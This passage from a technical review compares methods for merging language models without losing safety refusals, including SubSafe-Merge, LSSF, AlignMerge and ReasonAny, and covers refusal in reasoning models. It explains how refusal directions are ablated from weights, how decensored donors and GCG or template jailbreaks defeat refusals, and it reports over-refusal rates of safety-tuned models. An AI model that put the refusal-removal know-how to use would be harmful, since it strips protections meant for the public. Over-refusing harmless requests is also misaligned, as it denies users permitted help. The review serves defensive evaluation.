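If the task vector is (3, 4) and the subspace lies along the first axis, the overlap is 9/25, or 0.36, and SubSafe-Merge adds only (0, 4).

So few directions are enough because of how refusal is usually removed. The person altering the model finds a refusal direction r and removes it from each matrix's output to the activations by replacing W with W − rrᵀW. Every column of the difference rrᵀW is a multiple of r, so the decomposition recovers r. Ma and colleagues found that the subspace was close to one-dimensional and that their method worked equally well with one direction or eight. As a check, they removed only the strongest direction from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its harmful-response rate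 rose from 20% to 64%, while its GSM8K score fell only from 80% to 79%.

They then merged a donor model with refusal removed into three starting models, at a mixing weight of 0.6. The table gives harmful-response rates on 400 fixed prompts and on 50 prompts using GCG, an automated prompt search.

| Version | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, search | Llama, fixed | Llama, search | Mistral, fixed | Mistral, search |
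|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 48% | 17% | 22% | 48% | 50% |
| Plain merge | 46% | 54% | 31% | 34% | 59% | 68% |
| SubSafe-Merge | 18% | 36% | 18% | 16% | 48% | 66% |

The fixed-prompt rate returned to the starting model's level in all three cases, and the mathematics scores stayed within two points of the plain merge's. However, the donor made this repair unusually easy. Its task vector had an overlap of 0.993 on Qwen, so the projection deleted all but 0.7% of its squared length. That left SubSafe-Merge with almost nothing to add, and the result was nearly the starting model. Leaving out the donor would have worked just as well, because it had no skill to contribute. A convincing test would use a donor that had lost its refusals in the same way but had also learned something useful.

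The Qwen result under the search also shows that the adaptive test is noisy. The repaired model scored 36% and the starting model 48%, although the two are almost identical. With a second attack, which tries six public jailbreak templates, both models answered 76% of the prompts.

Ma and colleagues tested several other donors on Qwen, and the repair worked less well as the overlap fell.

| Donor | Overlap | Donor alone | Plain merge | SubSafe-Merge |
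|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal removed, same recipe as the reference model | 0.99 | 61% | 46% | 18% |
| Refusal removed, different recipe | 0.32 | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| Trained on Alpaca's general instructions | 0.03 | – | 28% | 29% |
| Decensored by ordinary training | 0.001 | 63% | 47% | 45% |

The last donor's developer had used SFT and preference data to train it to comply. Its task vector was only about an eighth as long as the safety vector and lay almost entirely outside the subspace, but it still more than doubled the starting model's harmful-response rate. SubSafe-Merge barely changed the result on fixed prompts and lowered the rate only from 62% to 60% under the search.

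Refusals can weaken in this way even when the projection works as intended. In the earlier formula for a layer's contribution to refusal, the projection makes the donor's own term, λ r · (Δx), zero when r lies in the subspace. But the donor also changes the earlier layers that produce x. If those layers no longer mark a request as harmful, activation along the refusal direction stays weak even though the weights that write to it are unchanged.

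The partial repair in the second row may have a simpler cause. Two people who estimate the refusal direction from different prompts will get different directions. For single-direction edits, the overlap is the square of the cosine between those directions. An overlap of 0.32 corresponds to a cosine of 0.57, which is within the range that Joad and colleagues found between directions for different kinds of refusal.

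Low overlap is therefore no evidence that a donor is safe. Donors that Ma and colleagues trained on mathematics, code, medicine, finance and law all had overlaps of about 0.001, the same as the decensored donor. Chance would produce a similar figure. Many of Qwen's matrices have 3,584 output dimensions, and eight directions are 0.2% of those, so an unrelated update would have an average overlap of about 0.002 in those matrices. High overlap does show that a donor contains a particular kind of refusal removal, even if its model card omits this.

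Ma and colleagues also report that SubSafe-Merge and SafeMERGE tied on the Qwen merge with the first donor. The two had similar fixed-prompt rates (18% and 17%), mathematics scores (80% and 81%) and rates under the template attack (76% and 74%). SafeMERGE had a lower rate under the search (24% compared with 36%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

However, the version of SafeMERGE in this comparison differs from the published method. It deletes a donor's entire change to a matrix if too much of that change lies inside the subspace estimated from the refusal-removed model. The published method blends in a safety LoRA when too little of the change lies inside a different subspace. The tie is therefore between deleting a donor's whole change to a matrix and deleting only certain directions from it.

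The two gave the same result because the donor's edits were concentrated in a few tensors. At each of three thresholds, the deletion rule removed the changes to 57 of the model's 339 weight tensors. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so an edit to two matrices per layer plus the token embeddings would account for the 57. Standard refusal removal edits those matrices. A donor with useful changes in them would be a better test, because deleting whole matrices would then discard some of its skill.

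### Projecting a safety vector before adding it

A developer can also apply the projection to the safety vector used to repair a model. Zhou and colleagues do this in LSSF (low-rank safety subspace fusion), a variation on RESTA that tries to leave out the part of the vector that impairs performance on general tasks.

LSSF adds only part of the safety vector to the fine-tuned model. To find that part, it runs the aligned model on 128 harmful prompts paired with the model's own refusals and records the output of each weight matrix. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the strongest directions in these outputs, projects the safety vector onto them and adds the result to the fine-tuned model.

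LSSF keeps a different number of directions in each matrix, because some matrices seem to carry more information about safety than others. If σᵢ is the strength of direction i, its share of the total squared strength is pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ², and its contribution to the entropy is −pᵢ log pᵢ. LSSF adds up these contributions, starting with the strongest direction, until the sum exceeds a chosen fraction η of the total entropy. This rule gives weaker directions more influence than a cutoff on squared strength would. For example, if four directions have shares of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, the first two account for 90% of the squared strength but only 67% of the entropy, so with η = 0.8 LSSF keeps three.

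The table shows results after LoRA training to sort news articles and Yahoo Answers questions by topic. Each cell gives the classification accuracy and then the share of AdvBench's harmful instructions that the model refused.

| Model and task | Fine-tuned | RESTA | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, news | 86%, 4% | 69%, 51% | 85%, 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Yahoo | 63%, 4% | 25%, 33% | 64%, 100% |
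| Qwen2.5-7B, news | 91%, 9% | 92%, 99% | 92%, 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Yahoo | 68%, 20% | 63%, 94% | 68%, 100% |

LSSF did far better than RESTA on Llama, but the two were close on Qwen. RESTA made the Llama models much worse at their task, and they still failed to refuse many harmful requests, which suggests that its settings were poorly suited to Llama. The paper's discussion suggests that the training sets contained some harmful examples. If so, the low refusal rates before repair overstate how much harmless fine-tuning alone weakens refusal.

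A second experiment better supports the idea that a safety vector contains a separable safety part. Zhou and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a jailbreak dataset. Its refusal rate on a set of internet jailbreak prompts rose from 81% to 92%, but its score on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard fell from 68.3 to 20.0. Adding only the projected part of that weight change to the original model also raised refusals to 92%, and the reasoning score was 68.5.

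The difference is large, but projection also makes the vector smaller, while DARE, which Zhou and colleagues used for comparison, leaves the average change at full size. Scaling the whole vector down to the length of the projected one would show whether the choice of directions matters or only the vector's size. The experiments also lack harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so a model with a 100% refusal rate could also be refusing many harmless requests.

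### AlignMerge and LED-Merging

Instead of deleting every change inside a subspace, a merging program can make such changes costly. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, call their version of this AlignMerge. It searches for a change δ to the aligned model that minimizes the sum of three terms:

- Σ λₖ‖δ − τₖ‖²(G), the distance from each donor's task vector τₖ
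- a constant times ‖P(A)δ‖²(F), a penalty on movement within an alignment subspace
- another constant times max(0, A(min) − A)², a penalty if the alignment score A falls below a set minimum

Both distances use Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a change in each weight. In an example from the paper, the first of two coordinates is nine times as sensitive as the second, so moving one unit along it counts nine times as much.

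With one donor and independent coordinates, the first two terms reduce to g(δ − τ)² + cδ², which is minimized at δ = τ · g / (g + c). If g = 1 and the alignment penalty c is 4 on the first coordinate and 0 on the second, the donor's change (−0.4, 1) becomes (−0.08, 1). As the penalty on the first coordinate grows, that coordinate goes to zero, which is the hard removal used in SubSafe-Merge. This penalty ignores sign too, so by itself it would also shrink changes that improve alignment, and only the third term distinguishes better alignment from worse.

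The alignment score is the Alignment Quality Index, which measures how cleanly a model's internal activations separate safe from unsafe examples. It doesn't depend on how an answer is worded. Roy and colleagues report that AlignMerge improved this index and lowered toxicity more than TIES, SafeMERGE and MergeAlign did in five model families. They also report that it matched or exceeded the best donor on skills. Removing the second term let the merges drift much further within the alignment subspace, and removing the third let the score fall below its minimum.

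The index is weak evidence for the method because AlignMerge optimizes it directly, and because a merge could keep safe and unsafe prompts well separated internally and still answer the unsafe ones. Toxicity and an AI judge's verdicts are better evidence.

LED-Merging (location, election and disjoint), a 2025 method, selects individual weights. It uses gradients to locate the weights that matter most to each model, combines scores from several models to elect the important ones, and keeps conflicting updates on separate weights, so a model merged in for its skills can't overwrite a weight reserved for safety. Its developers report fewer harmful answers with most of the skill preserved. Ma and colleagues note that those tests, like most in this area, used fixed prompts and a narrow set of models. Changes to other weights can also still bypass the reserved ones, as in the freezing experiment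 by Wei and colleagues.

### What a safety subspace captures

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) present the main challenge to these methods in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They estimated the safety subspace in five Llama and Qwen models, both from the difference between aligned and pretrained weights and from the difference made by safety training alone. Then they fine-tuned the models on mathematics, harmful answers, or a mixture with 20% harmful examples.

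The subspace does not appear to be specific to safety, because it contained about the same share of the squared length of the updates from harmful training and from mathematics training. That share was no larger than for random directions. Changes within the subspace had stronger effects than random changes of the same size, but they made the mathematics model better at mathematics as well as making the harmful model more harmful.

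Removing the subspace from the mixed update also failed to reduce harm without reducing accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B, the mixed training had raised mathematics accuracy from 74% to 81% and the average harm score from 1.30 to 1.96 on a 1-to-5 scale. As Ponkshe and colleagues removed more directions, accuracy and harm fell together. Removing the top alignment directions reduced harm at about the same rate as removing random ones, and it lowered accuracy more.

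They also compared the main directions of the updates with one another. The mathematics and harmful updates had more in common with each other than either had with the alignment update, even though alignment and harmful training would be expected to share directions because they affect safety in opposite ways. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the strongest directions are those in which any training is effective, and that filtering by them limits how much a model changes but does not control whether the change is good.

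This result applies most directly to Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE, which use the difference between aligned and pretrained weights. Refusals are only a small part of that difference. Still, the table for Llama-3.1 doesn't show the proportional loss that Ponkshe and colleagues found. Safe LoRA removed about three quarters of the added harm on DirectHarm but less than a tenth of the gain in mathematics. The two studies differ in important ways. Safe LoRA changes only some matrices, Djuhera et al. tuned its threshold on the test prompts, and their mathematics data contained no harmful examples. Damage that harmless training causes by accident may be easier to remove than harmful behavior that a model has learned from examples.

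This objection applies less to SubSafe-Merge, which takes its subspace from a refusal-removed model, a source that Ponkshe and colleagues did not test. Deleting that subspace from Qwen removed many refusals and almost no skill, so it is fairly specific to refusal. But it captures only one mechanism the model needs to refuse, and the decensored donor shows that training can stop refusals without changing that mechanism. A narrow estimate therefore misses damage elsewhere, while a broad one includes general learning along with safety. No published estimate avoids both problems, and an error in the estimate affects every later step of a method that relies on it.

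None of these methods has made a merge more robust to adaptive attack than its starting model. Even if SubSafe-Merge removes every harmful part of the donor's change, the result is the starting model with an added skill and the same weaknesses, as the template attack on Qwen showed.

SafeMERGE and LSSF can also add safety training that the starting model never had, and both lowered harmful-response rates below the starting model's in some experiments. But those experiments used fixed prompts, including LSSF's jailbreak prompts, which were copied from the internet and not adapted to the model. Someone whose starting model fails an adaptive test will probably need a different starting model or more safety training, because a better projection can only protect existing robustness.

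## Merging reasoning models with safety-tuned models

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before it answers. Most of the models discussed so far answer at once, and their refusals depend heavily on the first few words of the answer. In a reasoning model, the chain of thought comes between the request and those words, so a merge can disturb a refusal in more places.

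### Where the decision to refuse falls

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether reasoning affects a model's decision whether to refuse, using four open models. Three of them, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, learned to reason by distillation, which here means fine-tuning on text that a larger reasoning model wrote. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, learned through reinforcement learning, and OpenAI also trained it to reason about written safety rules.

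The team collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. For each prompt, a model wrote five separate chains of thought, then five answers for each chain. An automatic judge scored how fully each answer complied, from 0 to 1. If the model had decided whether to comply before it started reasoning, the five answers that follow one chain would vary about as much as all 25 answers.

In all four models, fixing the chain reduced the variation for many prompts. In the clearest cases, the standard deviation fell from about 0.5, when roughly half the answers complied, to almost zero. Small group size explains only a little of this fall, because groups of five would still have an average standard deviation of about 0.43 on such prompts if the chain made no difference.

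To find where in its reasoning the model decides, the team took 32 prompts on which the reasoning clearly determined the outcome. They cut each chain of reasoning after every sentence and had the model continue ten times from each cut. In the distilled Llama model, most of the variation in the decision disappeared early, often after the first sentence, while in GPT-OSS-20B it declined gradually. Opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led the Llama model to opposite decisions, and the same sentences had broadly similar effects on a Qwen model distilled from the same teacher.

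Distilled models may therefore have a form of shallow alignment that depends on the opening of the reasoning rather than the opening of the answer. However, the team chose prompts where the reasoning mattered most, so the result doesn't show how often a refusal depends on one sentence. The two models also differ in both size and training.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also looked for a refusal direction in the activations. Suppressing it made all four models comply more often, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and it typically cut their scores on reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Refusal seems harder to separate from other abilities in these models. Repairs that protect only a few directions, such as SubSafe-Merge, may therefore work less well on them, though Yamaguchi and colleagues did not merge any models.

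### The refusal cliff

A reasoning model can also detect that a request is harmful and then answer it. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations at one token to estimate the probability of a refusal. After training on 256 examples, made up of refusals of AdvBench's harmful instructions and ordinary answers from a chat dataset, the probe correctly classified more than 95% of held-out examples. They then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

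In the poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose during reasoning and levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, the fixed marker that closes the reasoning. The team calls this fall the refusal cliff. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which did better on safety tests, showed little or no fall.

Yin and colleagues interpret the high scores as an intention to refuse. However, the two halves of the probe's training data differ in subject as well as outcome, so a high score may partly reflect the model recognizing harmful subject matter rather than preparing to refuse. The team's intervention provides stronger evidence. They found a small set of attention heads that pushed the score down, and switching off 3% of the heads reduced the share of harmful prompts answered to below 10%.

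The distilled Llama model often seemed to decide at the beginning of its reasoning, while the cliff comes at the end. These findings can both be true because one experiment measured what the model eventually did and the other measured what a classifier could read from a model's activations. An opening sentence might commit a model to answering while its activations still show signs of recognized harm, which drop only at the end of the reasoning.

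This means that a merged model could fail to refuse harmful requests even if it still recognizes them. A tester should therefore score the reasoning and the answer separately. Dangerous instructions can appear in the reasoning even when the model refuses in its answer, and reasoning that notes a danger doesn't guarantee a safe answer. Sampling several reasoning chains per prompt also helps, since the model might decide differently from one run to the next.

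### How ReasonAny selects weights

Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonAny*, merged reasoning models with safety-tuned ones directly. For the safety parent, they took an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model and trained it further, using LoRA, on the data from Safety-Tuned LLaMAs. The reasoning parent was a DeepSeek-R1 distilled model of the same size. Their method has five steps:

1. Subtract the pretrained model from each parent to get a reasoning task vector τ(r) and a safety task vector τ(s).
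2. Run each parent on 100 examples from its own field, and measure how strongly the loss responds to each weight. The score for weight j is the average of |∂L/∂θⱼ|, the size of its gradient.
3. Select the 5% of weights with the highest scores in the safety parent and the 5% with the lowest scores in the reasoning parent.
4. Drop any weight that is in both sets.
5. Add the selected entries of both task vectors to the pretrained model at full strength.

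If m(r) and m(s) are lists with a 1 for each selected weight and a 0 for every other, the result is

θ(merged) = P + m(r)τ(r) + m(s)τ(s)

At least 90% of the weights keep their pretrained values, and no weight receives changes from both parents.

Yang and colleagues choose the weights with the lowest gradients for reasoning, even though a small change to these weights should matter least. They base the choice on an experiment in which they added only part of the reasoning task vector to the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B. The model solved 83.2% of the GSM8K problems when they added the 10% of entries with the lowest gradients, but collapsed when they added those with the highest.

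They conclude that reasoning ability lies mainly in the low-gradient weights. A simpler explanation is that the pretrained model could already solve many school mathematics problems, and changing the low-gradient weights barely affected that ability. Harder problems would better test whether reasoning has transferred.

### Results at three sizes

The table gives GSM8K scores in percent and the number of problems solved out of 30 from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. An automatic rater assigns the harmfulness score, which has a maximum of 4.0. The last column is the harmful-response rate on HarmBench. Lower is better for these last two measures, but one chart in the paper subtracts the harmfulness score from 4.0, so higher is better there.

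| Size and model | GSM8K | AIME | Harmfulness | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, safety parent | 69.4 | 4 | 1.18 | 8% |
| 7B, reasoning parent | 87.2 | 18 | 1.91 | 46% |
| 7B, linear | 50.4 | 0 | 2.08 | 31% |
| 7B, TIES | 0.8 | 2 | 1.95 | 2% |
| 7B, ReasonAny | 86.3 | 10 | 1.19 | 8% |
| 14B, safety parent | 75.7 | 6 | 1.10 | 6% |
| 14B, reasoning parent | 86.4 | 19 | 1.66 | 21% |
| 14B, linear | 50.6 | 4 | 1.27 | 10% |
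| 14B, TIES | 79.8 | 2 | 2.46 | 56% |
| 14B, ReasonAny | 85.4 | 14 | 1.10 | 3% |
| 32B, safety parent | 83.0 | 7 | 1.20 | 4% |
| 32B, reasoning parent | 94.9 | 22 | 1.53 | 26% |
| 32B, linear | 82.3 | 5 | 1.33 | 6% |
| 32B, TIES | 91.5 | 10 | 2.31 | 46% |
| 32B, ReasonAny | 91.5 | 17 | 1.23 | 4% |

ReasonAny was about as safe as the safety parent at every size and kept nearly all of the reasoning parent's GSM8K score. At 14B it scored 85.44, compared with 86.43 for the reasoning parent and 50.57 for linear merging. On AIME it lost between a quarter and almost half of the problems the reasoning parent solved, but still did much better than the safety parent. On 500 other competition problems, the 7B merge scored 69.4%, below both the safety parent (74.0%) and the reasoning parent (86.2%). Some reasoning transferred, but much less than the GSM8K scores alone suggest.

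Another 32B merge used QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba. ReasonAny scored 91.1 on GSM8K, compared with 95.4 for the parent, 64.7 for TIES and 28.3 for linear merging. ReasonAny's advantage was much smaller with the 8-billion-weight Llama models, where it scored 77.8 on GSM8K and answered 2% of the HarmBench prompts. Linear merging scored 75.3 and answered 4%.

There are reasons to be cautious about the other methods' scores. The 14B linear merge solved only half of the school problems but 80.8% of the 500 competition problems, which suggests a problem with the format or length of its answers rather than a loss of reasoning. Several 7B scores, including the GSM8K figures for linear merging and TIES, are identical to the second decimal in a separate experiment with a medical parent, which is very unlikely if the merges were really different. Yang and colleagues also tried nine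 combinations of settings for ReasonAny on some of the same benchmarks, but they list only fixed settings for the other methods.

TIES may have failed at 7B because of a mismatched base model. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, DeepSeek made the 7B reasoning model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, but ReasonAny subtracted the general Qwen2.5-7B. The reasoning task vector therefore also contains the differences between those two models. The 14B and 32B reasoning models do come from the general Qwen2.5 models, and TIES kept most of the GSM8K score at those sizes. But DARE scored only 0.5 with the Llama models, where the base model was correct, so a mismatch can't explain every collapse.

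At 14B and 32B, TIES produced models that were less safe than either parent. Its settings appear to discard 90% of each parent's weight changes, including those from the safety parent's alignment training, which may explain the drop in safety.

### What the safety scores miss

The 7B TIES merge answered only 2% of the HarmBench prompts because it could barely produce coherent text. Its perplexity on ordinary text was 2,420, compared with 9.3 for ReasonAny, and HarmBench's classifier doesn't count gibberish as harmful.

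ReasonAny is one of the few merges scored on the safety of its reasoning text as well as its answers. OpenAI's o4-mini rated the reasoning from 0 to 5, with higher being safer. At 7B, ReasonAny scored 4.86, the safety parent 4.90 and the reasoning parent 4.61. But the collapsed TIES and DARE merges also scored 4.86, and the reasoning parent scored nearly as high despite answering 46% of the HarmBench prompts. The rating is therefore weak evidence of whether a merge reasons safely.

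It is also unclear whether anyone tested these merges against adaptive attacks. In the paper's list of datasets, the first safety test uses optimized adversarial suffixes, but a different benchmark appears in the results tables. The harmfulness score for the 7B merge is 1.19 in the main results and 0.84 in a later comparison, which adds to the doubt. None of the 15 datasets measures over-refusal, which is a serious gap because the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs data used for the safety parent can cause it.

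### Training the reasoning model directly

The main alternative is to give the reasoning model its own safety training. Yin and colleagues selected the 700 examples with the largest refusal cliffs from a set of about 40,000 and fine-tuned two distilled DeepSeek models on them. The 7B model's harmful-response rate on JailbreakBench fell from 31.2% to 3.0%, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell only from 45.4% to 44.7%. Training on the full set lowered the harmful-response rate to 1.0% and the MMLU-Pro score to 42.9%. Yin and colleagues did not report over-refusal for these models.

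Safety tuning can greatly increase over-refusal. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested two safety-tuned variants of the same 7B model. SafePath trains a model to begin its reasoning with a fixed safety reminder, and STAR-1 trains it on 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety rules. Both variants avoided fulfilling any plainly stated harmful request, compared with 72% for the original model. But the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with SafePath and to 36.4% with STAR-1.

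In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with the same two methods and got very different results. The table gives percentages for all the 7B versions.

| Version | Harmful, HarmBench (Lee) | Over-refusal (Lee) | Over-refusal (Fu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| SafePath | 55.2 | 0.0 | 41.2 |
| STAR-1 | 53.0 | 2.4 | 36.4 |
| DirectRefusal | 52.3 | 43.6 | – |
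| ThinkSafe | 40.2 | 0.4 | – |

This is probably because Lee and colleagues trained their versions with LoRA, which changed the model much less. With LoRA, SafePath and STAR-1 caused almost no over-refusal but also barely reduced harmful answers. DirectRefusal, which teaches the model to refuse after short, fixed reasoning, did worst on both measures.

Lee and colleagues' method, ThinkSafe, shows that safety training need not cause heavy over-refusal. They tell the model that a prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, and the model writes its own reasoning and refusal. After a safety classifier filters these responses, they train the model on the remaining ones, without the added instruction, and on its ordinary answers to harmless prompts. On Qwen3-8B, this lowered the harmful-response rate on HarmBench from 35.1% to 9.1%, while over-refusal rose from 0.4% to 1.2% and the average reasoning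 score rose from 76.1 to 78.4. The reasoning in the refusals seems to matter. When the team removed it from the training data for the 7B DeepSeek model, the average of the model's harmful-response and over-refusal rates rose from 29.5% to 44.4%.

These results are hard to compare with ReasonAny's because the two studies used different judges, and the original 7B model's HarmBench score was 46% in one and 57% in the other. ReasonAny reduced the 7B model's harmful answers by a larger proportion than ThinkSafe did. But ThinkSafe preserved the model's AIME score (49.6% before training and 51.3% after), while ReasonAny lost almost half of it.

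Merging doesn't avoid safety training either, since Yang and colleagues had to train the safety-tuned parent. A fairer comparison would be to fine-tune the reasoning parent on the same safety data, then test both it and the merged model on XSTest and AIME. If the merged model kept more reasoning ability or refused fewer harmless prompts, that would be a good reason to train a separate safety-tuned parent. Otherwise, someone who can do the training would do better to apply it directly to the reasoning model.
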